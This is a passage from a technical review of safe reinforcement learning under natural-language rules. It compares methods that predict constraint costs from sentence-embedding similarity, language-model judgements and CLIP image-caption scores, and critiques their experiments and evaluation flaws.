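| Wiping: touches permitted object | 56% | 70% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct choices | 80% | 82% |
| Stacking four blocks: correct choices | 64% | 44% |

In the carrying task, the arm touched the forbidden object much less often than the permitted one when both were familiar. With new objects, the rates were 52% for the forbidden object and 60% for the permitted one, so the filter barely distinguished between them. Stacking three blocks went as well with new colours as with old ones, perhaps because a colour is easier to recognise than an object such as a moka pot. When the sentence named a cube but the scene contained only cylinders of the new colours, the arm still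 chose the cylinder of the right colour in 64% of cases. This helps if the person misnamed the object, but the arm should have stopped if they meant what they wrote.

The labels again came from handwritten formulas, this time for distances in the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could supply the labels instead. On 500 images, half of which showed a violation, the most accurate of eleven models detected only 56% of the violations. Several others detected almost none because they classified nearly every image as safe.

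A new object is also a fairly mild change, because every rule in the carrying and wiping tasks is "avoid" followed by an object's name, and every rule in the stacking tasks is "grasp" followed by a colour and a shape. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the filter handles only the types of rule it was trained on and does not guarantee compliance with any of them. A limit on how often the arm may touch an object would require a different formula for $h$, a count of past contacts and retraining.

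## Using a similarity threshold as the training cost

The interpreter and the translator learned from examples of violations, which a program could label only because someone had already coded the rules. Lou and colleagues try to do without those labels. Their system describes the agent's situation in a sentence, compares the sentence with the rule, and assigns a cost of 1 if their similarity passes a threshold.

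### From a rule to a cost

People often state rules indirectly. *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, a 2024 preprint by Wang, Fang and colleagues, includes a rule that robots have magic shoes for lava and meadow but cannot swim. The rule forbids water, but the only surfaces it names are the two safe ones. An encoder could easily place this rule closer to "the agent is on lava" than to "the agent is on water".

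Lou and colleagues therefore first have a language model, GPT-3.5, shorten the rule to what it forbids, such as "avoid water". A program called a descriptor then examines the agent's observation and action and fills in a ready-made sentence template. A small Sentence-BERT encoder embeds both texts, and the system compares them:

$$\hat c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c, h_o) > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

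Here $h_c$ is the embedding of the shortened rule, $h_o$ is the embedding of the situation, and $T$ is the threshold. The table gives invented similarities for the rule "avoid water".

| Description of the situation | Cosine with the rule | T = 0.3 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on a water tile | 0.71 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| next to a water tile | 0.52 | flagged | flagged | not flagged |
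| on a lava tile | 0.36 | flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
| on a safe tile | 0.12 | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged |

As with "do not open the valve", the check works only because the prohibition has little effect on the encoder's output. This cost rule would fail with an encoder that properly separated "avoid water" from "on a water tile".

### Training the encoder and the agent

A ready-made encoder also tends to place "avoid water" close to "avoid lava", since they differ by one word. Lou and colleagues fine-tune the encoder on pairs of shortened rules to move such rules apart. The target $Y$ is 1 if both rules forbid the same thing and 0 if they don't, and the loss is

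$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac12\big(Y^i - \cos(h^i_{c_1}, h^i_{c_2})\big)^2$$

Suppose "avoid water" and "stay out of the pond" have a cosine of 0.6. Their target is 1, so they add 0.08 to the sum. "Avoid water" and "avoid lava", with a cosine of 0.7 and a target of 0, add 0.245, so training corrects the second pair more strongly. Fine-tuning lasts only 10 rounds, each with 128 randomly chosen pairs. None of these pairs contains a description of a situation, but the cost rule compares a rule with such a description. The method therefore depends on the improvement carrying over to descriptions.

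The agent learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. As in other Lagrangian methods, the agent trains on reward minus λ times cost, here with the predicted cost in place of the true one. For the reward, PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{reward}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

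$A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If ε is 0.2 and an action has an advantage of 2, making it 1.5 times as likely scores 2.4 and not 3, so the algorithm gains nothing by going beyond 1.2 times. A second term, $L^{\text{cost}}$, has the same form but uses the advantage in predicted cost. The full objective is

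$$L = L^{\text{reward}} - \lambda L^{\text{cost}} - c_1 L^{V} - c_2 L^{V_C}$$

The last two terms are the errors of networks that predict future reward and future cost, weighted by $c_1$ and $c_2$. The paper has a plus sign before the cost term, but maximising that version would encourage costly actions, so a minus sign was presumably intended. Because λ responds to the predicted cost, the budget limits the number of flags rather than violations.

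### What the experiments found

Lou and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with 20 rules for each task and four training runs per method. The first is a version of the HazardWorld grid by Yang and colleagues. The agent has 300 steps to collect a ball, a box and a key, whose values shrink over time, and is given a rule to avoid lava, water or grass. One layout has hazards placed at random, and the other has lava everywhere except on one winding path. The second task is SafetyGoal, in which a simulated robot drives to a series of goals and must avoid one of four kinds of hazard. Its three levels have 8, 16 and 24 hazards. The threshold is 0.4 in the grid and 0.55 in the robot task.

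For comparison, the researchers trained one agent with PPO for reward alone and others on the true costs, using PPO-Lagrangian and, in the robot task only, constrained policy optimization. The agents trained on true costs also received the embedded rule as an input. Lou and colleagues' agent broke the rules far less than the reward-only agent and was broadly comparable to the agents trained on true costs. In some tasks it broke the rules less often than they did.

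On the random grid layout, they also compared the predicted costs with the true ones. Precision was 89.8% and recall 98.0% with fine-tuning, against 87.4% and 86.6% without it. These percentages translate into the following counts for every 1,000 true violations:

| Encoder | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | 866 | 134 | 125 |
| Fine-tuned | 980 | 20 | 111 |

Fine-tuning cut misses by 85% and slightly reduced false alarms. Lowering the threshold would also have reduced misses, but only by flagging more cases, some of them presumably false alarms. Improving the encoder therefore helps more than adjusting the threshold, at least where a modest amount of fine-tuning is enough to improve it.

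Shortening the rules also reduced violations. On the layout with the single safe path, the agent averaged 3.2 violations per episode when the encoder received the shortened rules and 6.8 when it received the original wording. Reward was similar, so the agent did not become safer by doing less of the task.

Another test replaced the Sentence-BERT encoder with an LSTM, the older kind of network that Yang and colleagues used. The costs predicted with the LSTM were so inaccurate that training collapsed. But an agent that received the LSTM's embedding of the rule performed very well when trained with true costs. The policy only has to tell the rules apart, because it can learn from the cost what each one requires. Predicting the cost is much harder because the encoder must already relate the rule to the situation.

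Lou and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether each situation broke the rule. Agents trained on either model's answers did worse than those trained with the similarity check, though both models are now several generations old.

### The part people still write

The paper's main claim is that the method needs no true cost function at any stage of training or evaluation. That holds for the signal the agent receives, but the descriptor that supplies one side of each comparison is a program someone wrote for the task. Wang and colleagues give the templates for their own closely related grid. These templates describe an agent on a safe tile, on a hazard tile, next to a hazard tile or next to a ball, and the program fills in the kind of hazard.

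A program that can write "on a lava tile" has already detected that the agent is standing on lava. To obtain the true cost function, a programmer would only have to add which of the three hazards the current rule forbids. The language models provide this information instead, which is useful when people keep writing new rules, because one set of templates can serve them all. However, violations are detected mostly through the templates.

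Lou and colleagues object to conventional cost functions because the designer must know every harmful object in advance. The same objection applies to their descriptor. If its templates leave out broken glass, no description will match a user's instruction "don't step on broken glass". The agent will walk over the glass with no violations recorded, so the training costs won't show the error.

To choose the threshold well, a designer needs a sample of situations labelled as violations or not. This sample could be much smaller than the training sets for the interpreter and the translator, because it is used to set only one number. The rules are also simpler than HazardWorld's original ones. Each names one kind of hazard to avoid, and none sets a limit on repeated contact or depends on what the agent did earlier.

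### How the threshold changes training

Lou and colleagues report results for only one threshold per task, but their precision and recall show how a threshold affects the budget. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of flags for each true violation:

$$\frac{\text{flags}}{\text{violations}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

With the fine-tuned encoder this ratio is 1.09, so the system counts 9% too many violations. The ready-made encoder made more errors, but its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, giving a ratio of 0.99. The table shows what the ratio means for an agent that keeps to a budget of 5 flags per episode. Only the middle row uses reported figures.

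| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Flags per violation | True violations within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (invented) | 70% | 99% | 1.41 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 (reported) | 89.8% | 98.0% | 1.09 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 (invented) | 97% | 80% | 0.82 | 6.1 |

A low threshold makes the budget stricter than the designer intended, and a high one makes it looser. With the high threshold, the agent nominally satisfies its constraint but breaks the rule more than five times per episode.

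Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also changes as the agent learns. Suppose that early in training the agent breaks the rule 100 times in an episode and receives 98 correct flags and 11 false alarms. Later it breaks the rule only 5 times but still sets off 11 false alarms. Precision has fallen from 90% to about 31%, although neither the encoder nor the threshold has changed. The agent is well over a budget of 5 flags, so λ keeps rising until the agent also stops the harmless behaviour that causes the false alarms.

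Missed violations have the opposite effect, and average recall can hide misses concentrated in one rule. If 20 rules come up equally often and lead to equally many violations, missing 40% of the violations of one rule and none of the others still leaves overall recall at 98%. Because the policy receives the rule's embedding, it can learn that breaking that rule is penalized less often.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, show how large these effects can be. They trained agents on costs learned from people's judgements of behaviour, without written rules. One of their tasks is robot navigation, much like SafetyGoal, with a limit of 20 on the average true cost.

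| Cost used in training | Return | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Learned cost that is too high | 5.78 | 8.20 |
| Learned cost that is too low | 24.26 | 26.97 |
| Li and colleagues' corrected cost | 23.41 | 18.50 |

The agent with the excessive cost stayed far below the limit but lost three quarters of its return. The agent with the low cost exceeded the limit by about a third, and its return rose by only 3%. In a harder task with more obstacles, the excessive cost led to a negative return, so the agent would have done better standing still.

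In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), the excessive cost arises because an evaluator marks a whole stretch of behaviour as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Harmless steps that often appear in such stretches therefore acquire a cost. If feedback covers every situation, the ideal version of this cost can overstate the true cost but never understate it. A similarity check that misses even 2% of violations lacks this guarantee against understating the cost.

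A designer who knows that flags are too rare could lower the budget instead of the threshold. Li and colleagues tried this with their underestimated cost. Lowering the budget reduced violations, but the balance between return and safety was worse than with the corrected cost. A lower budget makes the agent more careful everywhere, including where the predicted cost is already right.

### Beating agents that know the true cost

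Lou and colleagues attribute their agent's occasional advantage over agents trained on true costs to false alarms. The system may flag risky but permitted actions, such as walking along the edge of a cliff, and so train a more cautious policy. This is plausible because, in the first table above, a threshold of 0.4 also flags the tile next to the water, and an agent that avoids this tile is less likely to step into the water by accident.

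But their figures don't show where the false alarms occur. False alarms beside the forbidden hazard would work as early warnings, much like the small costs that Dong and colleagues' translator assigns before a violation, while those on a permitted kind of hazard would only make the agent take detours. Overall, 9% too many flags is a modest excess, far smaller than the one that made Li and colleagues' agent so cautious. With four runs per method, some of the differences could be due to chance.

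The rewards don't suggest that the agent was overly cautious either. On the random grid layout, both the agent with predicted costs and the PPO-Lagrangian agent with true costs earned more than the agent trained for reward alone. According to the researchers, an agent that finishes quickly has fewer chances to break the rule and also earns more because the objects lose value over time. This benefit comes from having a cost at all and doesn't require false alarms.

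Wang and colleagues saw a similar occasional advantage in their multi-agent system but offered the opposite explanation. They conjecture that the cost module wrongly accepts some risky but rewarding actions, such as passing close to a hazard. Accepting these actions could explain a higher reward, but it is a poor explanation for fewer violations. Neither team measured the errors behind its explanation. An experiment could test whether false alarms make agents cautious near hazards by training agents on true costs plus artificial false alarms, placed beside hazards for one group and at random for another. If this caution is the cause, only the first group should break the rules less often while losing little reward.

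### SMALL: several agents under one rule

SMALL, short for Safe Multi-Agent reinforcement learning with natural Language constraints, extends the approach to teams of agents. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) released it as a preprint in 2024 and published the final version at AAAI, an AI conference. Two of them had also worked on Lou and colleagues' paper. Each agent gets its own description and predicted cost, and the system applies a single multiplier to the sum of all agents' costs. A budget of 4 therefore allows one agent to commit all four violations if its teammates commit none.

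SMALL fine-tunes its encoder on groups of three rules: an original, another that forbids the same thing, and one that forbids something else. With $d$ for the distance between embeddings and $m$ for a margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tri}} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\; m + d(E_1^k, E_2^k) - d(E_1^k, E_3^k)\big)$$

If the margin is 0.3 and the distances are 0.2 to the matching rule and 0.4 to the other, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the other rule is 0.5 away. Lou and colleagues' loss pushes cosines towards 1 and 0, whereas this one only requires the matching rule to be closer than the other by a set margin. This loss therefore gives less control over absolute similarity, which would be a drawback for a fixed threshold.

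SMALL has no such threshold. The system gives a language model the rule and the description and asks whether the agent has broken the rule. The answer $v^i_t$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the predicted cost for agent $i$ is

$$\hat c^i_t = v^i_t \cdot \max(0, s^i_t)$$

where $s^i_t$ is a score that rises with the cosine similarity between the rule and the description. The language model decides whether there is a violation, and similarity sets its price. If the model answers no, even a very high similarity adds nothing, so the encoder cannot correct a miss.

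Because the cost of a violation depends on its similarity score, a rule's wording affects how often agents can break it. If a plainly worded rule scores 0.8 when broken and an obscurely worded one scores 0.2, a budget of 4 permits five violations of the first and twenty of the second, even though the second is no less important. A fixed cost of 1 for every detected violation would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues do not report testing that version.

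### LaMaSafe and its results

Wang and colleagues built the LaMaSafe benchmark, which has three kinds of task. In the first, two agents on a grid look for their own balls while avoiding hazards and each other. In the second, simulated robots move towards changing goals among blue circles, green cubes and other robots. In the third, five learning cars share a motorway with five other cars under four rules from the UK Highway Code. Each rule violation in this task has a cost of 1, and each collision has a cost of 5.

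The baselines are MAPPO and HAPPO, two multi-agent versions of PPO. They receive the rule's embedding as an input but are trained for reward alone, so their training doesn't penalize violations. SMALL adds the predicted cost to each algorithm. Across the benchmark it greatly reduced violations, while reward stayed similar or fell slightly, by 10–15% in some of the motorway tests. These results are good evidence that the predicted cost carries useful information, but they don't show how much information is lost compared with a true cost.

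The 2024 preprint made that comparison with four ant-like robots in the hardest version of the second task. Wang and colleagues report that most SMALL agents performed about as well as agents with true costs, or slightly worse. The published paper leaves this test out.

Its most detailed results come from two ant-like robots in the easy version, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Reward | Violations |
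|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, no cost | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Full SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Similarity alone as the cost | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| No language model | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| No fine-tuning of the encoder | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| No filtering by the descriptor | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Random vector in place of the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |

The full system cut violations by 74% and reward by 7%. Using similarity alone cut violations slightly more, though the difference was well within the variation between runs, and it cut reward by more than half. Without a threshold or a yes-or-no answer, every step with a positive similarity adds to the training cost. A harmless situation that scores 0.1 at each step adds 100 over 1,000 steps, which gives the agents a strong incentive to avoid anything that resembles the rule.

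The row with no language model is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues say this version keeps only the encoder, which sounds the same as using similarity alone, but the results are very different. The preprint describes removing the "decoder", the type of model that also shortens the rules, so this version may have used the original wording. If so, similarity to a long, ambiguous rule gave little useful guidance, as in Lou and colleagues' test of rule shortening.

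It is also unclear which language model produced these results. The preprint names Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters for the yes-or-no check, while the published paper names a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. Both versions report the same numbers after rounding.

The rules make the benchmark easier than it looks because many of them differ only in wording. The preprint lists 83 sentences for the grid, and every one forbids water, permits lava and grass, and warns against collisions. Of the 86 sentences for the second task, the first 50 say to avoid blue circles. The rest are poetic, warning of pools of fallen sky, for example, but Wang and colleagues count contact with the same hazards as the violation. A system that ignored the sentence and always avoided blue circles and other robots would follow every rule on this list. The random-vector test shows that the cost module needs a meaningful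 embedding, but one fixed embedding of "avoid blue circles" might work as well as a new one for each sentence. The motorway rules differ more from one another, so SMALL's success with them is better evidence that the method can handle different rules.

### Moving to another task

Tacheny found that a threshold set for one encoder cannot safely be used with another. Lou and colleagues name the same encoder for both of their tasks but still use different thresholds, 0.4 and 0.55, presumably because the tasks differ in their rules and templates. In the invented example for "avoid water", raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.55 removes only the flag beside the water. If "on a water tile" had a cosine of 0.50, the same change would also remove the flag on the water, which is the only one that matters.

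SMALL does not require choosing a threshold, but the scale of the similarities still affects training because it determines the cost assigned to each violation. If descriptions in a new task have half the similarity to the rule, each violation adds half as much cost, and a designer would have to halve the cost budget to permit the same number of violations.

Neither team reports training an encoder on one task and using it unchanged on another. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs with 30 groups of three rules per round for 95 rounds. They say these rules came from a separate set, but an example in the preprint contains two sentences that also appear, with a collision warning added, in the list for the robot task. Without fine-tuning, violations nearly doubled and reward fell by almost half. An encoder tuned to distinguish blue circles from collisions may need similar fine-tuning before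 it can distinguish motorway rules. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, tested their translator in a new environment without further training, though with a hazard from its earlier training.

The descriptor is the hardest part to adapt to a new setting. Wang and colleagues call it "hand-engineered and therefore brittle", because a new sensor or a change in the observation format requires new code. They suggest learning the link between raw observations and language, so that the system could compare a rule directly with an image or a robot's recorded movements.

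## Comparing descriptions of danger with camera images

Lou and colleagues' system and SMALL both use a hand-written program to describe the agent's situation in words. A system with an image-text encoder such as CLIP does not need that program, because it can compare a camera image directly with a sentence such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and treat high similarity as a sign of danger.

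Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming tested this idea in three papers in 2026, and their conclusions changed. In June, *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) claimed that the comparison gives early warning of collisions. In September, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reported that none of the scores rises before a collision. In October, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) concluded that the score mainly reflects how closely an image resembles a racecar on a track.

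Earlier researchers used image-text similarity to reward agents for completing tasks. Fan and colleagues did so in Minecraft in 2022, and in 2024 Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid by using CLIP to score how closely images matched a single sentence. The closest forerunner is VLM-RL, a driving system by Zilin Huang and colleagues. It rewards the agent when camera images resemble a description of good driving more than one of bad driving, and combines this reward with vehicle measurements. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, it has no cost budget, so a designer cannot set a limit on collisions.

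### Eight captions and a confidence weight

In the main test, the agent drives a simulated racecar around a walled track with barriers. Each step in contact with a barrier counts as 1 toward a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The policy receives only numerical measurements. The simulator renders images only for CLIP, whose weights stay fixed.

Tetteh and Fleming wrote four captions about safe driving, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely". Four others describe danger, including "the racecar is off the track and unsafe". The system averages the image's cosine similarity with each group and subtracts:

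$$s_+ = \frac14\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{safe}}\cos(x,p), \qquad s_- = \frac14\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{danger}}\cos(x,q), \qquad m = s_+ - s_-$$

Here $x$ is the embedding of the image and $m$ is the margin. If the averages are 0.270 for the safe captions and 0.245 for the danger captions, the margin is only 0.025. This was the median margin in a sample of frames from the hardest racing level.

The system then converts the margin into a confidence weight between 0 and 1:

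$$\kappa = \left|\frac{2}{1+e^{-a(m-c)}} - 1\right|$$

With the usual settings, $a$ = 100 and $c$ = 0, a margin of 0.025 gives κ = 0.85 and a margin of 0.005 gives κ = 0.24. A margin of −0.025 also gives 0.85, because the formula ignores the sign. A high κ therefore means the two averages are far apart, whichever is higher. In June, Tetteh and Fleming presented κ as the optimal weight under a model of noise in CLIP's scores. By September, they described it only as a measure of confidence, not a probability of safety.

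### Two routes into training

The safe captions affect training through the reward. At each step, the agent receives the game's own reward $r_t$ plus a bonus:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + 0.1\,\kappa_t\,\frac{s_+ + 1}{2}$$

In the example above, the bonus is 0.1 × 0.85 × 0.635, or about 0.054 per step, which adds up to 54 points over an episode. An agent trained for the game's reward alone earned about 1.3 points per episode on the hardest level, so the bonus is far larger than the reward for the task it is meant to support.

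The danger captions affect training through the Lagrange multiplier. Let $\bar d$ be the average of $(s_- + 1)/2$ over a long batch of training steps. The system raises λ when the following quantity is positive and lowers it when it is negative:

$$g = (J_C - H) + 0.01\,(\bar d - 0.5)$$

Ordinarily, λ responds only to $J_C - H$, the amount by which the agent has already exceeded its budget. If images look more dangerous shortly before a collision, the second term should make λ respond sooner. Tetteh and Fleming therefore used "about to crash" in the danger captions instead of "has crashed".

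### The claim of early warning

In June, Tetteh and Fleming illustrated the claim with a single episode in which the danger score rose several steps before contact. They supported it with four other results:

- On the hardest racing level, agents trained with the full method had an average cost of 22.5, and four of the five runs stayed within budget. Without the confidence weight, the average cost was 40.2.
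- In MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, catastrophic episodes fell from 41% to 26% at medium difficulty. An episode is catastrophic if its cost exceeds four times the budget.
- κ was higher in a frame with contact than in one without it 82% of the time on one racing level and 78% on a harder one, where chance is 50%.
- λ appeared to rise faster in training when it included the danger score.

None of these four results measures whether a score changes before a collision. Training with the bonus could reduce collisions for many reasons, and the third result concerns frames where the car is already touching something.

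That third result also depends on a calibration step that reverses the meaning of κ. Calibration sets $c$ to the median margin, so unusually low and high margins both produce high confidence. On the harder level, the median margin was 0.0144 in contact frames and 0.0195 in the others. With the usual settings, these margins give κ values of 0.62 and 0.75, so confidence is lower during contact. With the calibrated settings, $a$ = 184 and $c$ = 0.0195, they give 0.44 and 0. Calibrated κ picks out contact frames, but it also multiplies the reward bonus, so the agent gets a larger bonus while touching a barrier. Tetteh and Fleming add that they calibrated κ on the same frames they used to test it.

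### Better tests of the trained agents

In MetaDrive, Tetteh and Fleming meant to test agents on unfamiliar roads, numbered from 10,000 upwards. But the simulator divides each number by the size of its pool of roads and uses the remainder. With a pool of 100, road 10,007 becomes road 7, which the agents might have seen in training. Tetteh and Fleming noticed this in June and reported enlarging the pool to 10,000, but road 10,007 would still become road 7. The simulator also changed the traffic at every restart and carried information over from one episode to the next.

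The September paper fixed the traffic, started a fresh simulator for each episode and ran 50 episodes per trained agent instead of 20. The roads still came from the training pool. The table gives the share of catastrophic episodes, first without image scores and then with them. It includes Bullet, a simpler simulator in which a car must reach a goal among hazards.

| Setting | June | September | Change in September, 95% interval |
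|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 points |
| MetaDrive, medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 points |
| MetaDrive, hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 points |
| Bullet | 7.5% → 5.0% | 13.2% → 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 points |

June's best result disappeared in September, and a new one appeared at a different difficulty. Some of the trained agents had also changed, so the better evaluation may not explain the whole difference. June's confidence interval was too narrow because it was calculated as if episodes were independent, even though results varied greatly between runs. At medium difficulty, for example, the comparison agents' catastrophe rates ranged from 15% to 60%. The September intervals account for this variation.

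The improvement on the hard setting was measured over ten runs per method, and the run with image scores did better in nine of the ten matched pairs. But when Tetteh and Fleming repeated the configuration with five runs, the catastrophe rate was 27.6%, not far below the 31.6% without image scores. Some of the agents also seem to have avoided collisions by hardly driving. With image scores, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without. On the easy setting, all three runs did worse with image scores, and the researchers have not found out why.

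Changing the captions made little difference to this pattern. Two other caption sets, one of which had a single general sentence for safety and another for danger, also lowered the catastrophe rate on the hard setting and raised it on the easy one.

The racing result fared worse. Almost all of the return of about 32 seen in June came from the bonus, and the agents earned 0.06 when tested without it. The method had seemed to combine that return with low cost, while competing methods kept costs down by barely moving. None of the 1,000 racing episodes that the researchers examined for progress completed any of the track's seven stages, so a low cost largely reflects how little the car moved. Agents trained with matching settings but no image scores had fewer catastrophic episodes (2.5% compared with 8.0%), though there were only two such runs.

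The danger captions had almost no effect on λ. With an average danger score of 0.624, their term adds about 0.0012 to $g$, which is equivalent to lowering the budget from 25 to 24.9988. By comparison, the agent's cost typically differed from the budget by about 15. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the logs of 189 training runs with the term removed, λ changed by at most 0.00036.

A larger weight would not have provided early warning either. The system averages the danger score over complete episodes from a batch of 20,000 steps, which would remove the timing information from even a perfect collision detector. The agent receives the reward bonus at each step, so the bonus could still help if the score changed before a collision.

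### A drop where the researchers expected a rise

To test this, Tetteh and Fleming compared racing steps soon followed by contact with steps that were not. They looked from 1 to 40 steps ahead, or up to 1.6 seconds, and tested κ, the margin and the two caption scores. In every comparison, the step before contact had the higher score less than half the time, with probabilities ranging from 14.9% to 49.7%. Even similarity to the danger captions was usually lower before contact.

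In October, Tetteh and Fleming examined this drop using policies trained without the image scores, so the cars could not have adapted their driving to the scores. For each contact that followed at least 20 contact-free steps, they measured κ 5, 10 and 15 steps beforehand and compared it with κ at a contact-free moment in the same episode. Across 130 contacts, κ fell about 20 steps (0.8 seconds) before contact. The average drop was 0.16, roughly 0.8 standard deviations of κ's variation within an episode, and it stayed about the same size until contact.

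The September and October findings are compatible. In September the researchers looked for a score that would rise before a collision, as an alarm should, and found none. Their figures already pointed to a fall, but part of it came from differences between episodes. With those differences removed, a low κ picked out the step before contact at most 58% of the time when looking 20 or 40 steps ahead, below the 60% the researchers had set as evidence of warning. October's comparison within each episode was better suited to finding a small drop.

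A drop in similarity can help predict a collision even if CLIP hasn't recognised the barrier. All eight captions describe a car, and most suggest a track or road. When the car turns sideways or leaves its line, it is more likely to hit something, and the image may also match the captions less closely, even with no barrier in view.

### What each control rules out

If CLIP were detecting barriers, the drop in κ should depend on where the barriers are, so Tetteh and Fleming compared moments before contact with contact-free moments when the nearest barrier was at a similar distance and angle. With this matching, the drop shrank only from 0.16 to between 0.13 and 0.15, so nearby barriers cannot explain most of it. The drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest barrier was far away but only 0.34 when it was close, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. A barrier detector should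 produce the opposite pattern, although the researchers did not directly test the difference between the two figures.

Other controls kept the images and changed the captions. The table shows how average similarity to each set changed before contact, in standard deviations.

| Captions | Change before contact | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe captions | −0.527 | −0.865 to −0.191 |
| Safe captions, negated | −0.507 | −0.844 to −0.170 |
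| Absurd claims about the racecar | −0.363 | −0.732 to +0.004 |
| Original danger captions | −0.233 | −0.546 to +0.099 |
| Unrelated scenes | +0.441 | +0.031 to +0.857 |

Negating the safe captions barely changed the result, so the drop does not depend on their claim that the car is driving safely. This fits the earlier evidence that "not" has little effect on CLIP's scores. Even captions such as "the racecar is made of cheese" gave a drop, though a less certain one.

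Similarity to the unrelated captions, such as "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table", rose before contact, so the images were not becoming less similar to every sentence. The subject of a caption affects how similarity changes, even if how the caption describes that subject does not.

The results for individual captions show the same pattern. Similarity to the caption about being "off the track and unsafe" fell by 0.53, the largest drop the researchers list. It should have risen if CLIP understood that the car was leaving the track. Similarity to the two danger captions that mention a collision but not the track fell by 0.26 and 0.08, neither clearly different from zero.

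Tetteh and Fleming also measured what all eight captions have in common. Let $\bar t$ be the average of their embeddings, and write each caption as $t_i = \bar t + \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is what distinguishes it from the others. Subtracting the danger average from the safe average removes $\bar t$:

$$m = \frac14\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{safe}} x\cdot\delta_i - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{danger}} x\cdot\delta_i\Big)$$

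The margin therefore contains none of the captions' shared direction. Yet a separate score that uses only this direction, $x\cdot\bar t$, also dropped before contact, by 0.42. That is 73% as large as the margin's drop of 0.58. So a score can drop before contact without contrasting safe and dangerous language.

The contrast between safe and danger captions still contributes something. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight captions into two groups of four, the original division produced the third-largest drop, although the two that produced larger drops mixed safe and danger captions. The margin also dropped more than several measures of how unusual an image is, so it does more than detect novelty in general. But the amount of edge detail, which requires neither CLIP nor captions, dropped about two thirds as much as the margin. With only three policies, the researchers could not establish that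 the margin was better.

### Changing the camera

In the October paper, Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether the signal persists when the viewpoint changes. They rendered the same moments through four cameras, so only the picture changed. They repeated this in two other simulated tasks, in which cars drove almost at random and a "contact" meant entering a hazard zone. The table gives the change in κ before contact, in standard deviations. Bold figures have 95% intervals that exclude zero.

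| Task | Driver's view | Following camera | Near overhead | Far overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | **−0.45** | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| CarButton | **−0.22** | **−0.15** | **−0.22** | −0.12 |
| PointGoal | 0.00 | +0.05 | **−0.58** | **−0.36** |

The racing figure is smaller than the 0.8 reported above because it covers ten policies instead of three. In racing, only the driver's view gave a clear signal. Tetteh and Fleming predicted the same pattern for the other two tasks, but in PointGoal the signal appeared only in the overhead view.

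One possible explanation was that PointGoal's hazards are flat discs, which are hard to see from the driver's seat. The researchers made them 30 times taller without changing how the cars moved. The driver's view did not become clearly more informative, so the test did not support this explanation. For now, a designer cannot predict which camera will work and has to test each one.

κ showed no clear change at any point around 416 contacts. MetaDrive's images come from directly above, which also undermines the explanation Tetteh and Fleming gave in June for the driving results. They had attributed the results to what a forward-facing dashboard camera could see in light, moderate and heavy traffic, but the two later papers describe an overhead view.

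### Larger encoders and clearer captions

Most of the caption controls used one small version of CLIP, which barely separates safe captions from danger captions. In its embedding space, the average similarity between a safe caption and a danger caption is 0.883, the same as between two safe captions. The scores for the two groups therefore tend to move together, and the danger score can rise only slightly while the safe score falls.

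A larger version of CLIP separates the same captions better. Tetteh and Fleming found that with it, the danger score rose by 0.84 standard deviations before contact, as an alarm should. With the small version, the score rose by 0.39 standard deviations when they replaced the eight captions with two short labels, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision". The score rose less consistently with a vision-language model that answers yes-or-no questions about the image.

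A better encoder might still detect the hazard. The researchers did not test the larger version with the negated, absurd and unrelated captions, so its rising danger score could also come from some other feature of the scene. All the tests took place in simulators, and CLIP may recognise rendered barriers more or less easily than real ones.

### Training with a constant confidence

The remaining evidence for the method was the lower catastrophe rate on MetaDrive's hard setting. To find out whether this lower rate depended on κ responding to the image, Tetteh and Fleming trained two more groups of agents. One group used κ = 0.85, its average in earlier driving, at every step. The other used κ values recorded in a different episode, so they varied naturally but were unrelated to the current image. Each agent then drove 200 test episodes.

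| Confidence in training | Runs | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No image scores | 10 | 28.1% |
| From the current image | 10 | 19.2% |
| Constant at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% |
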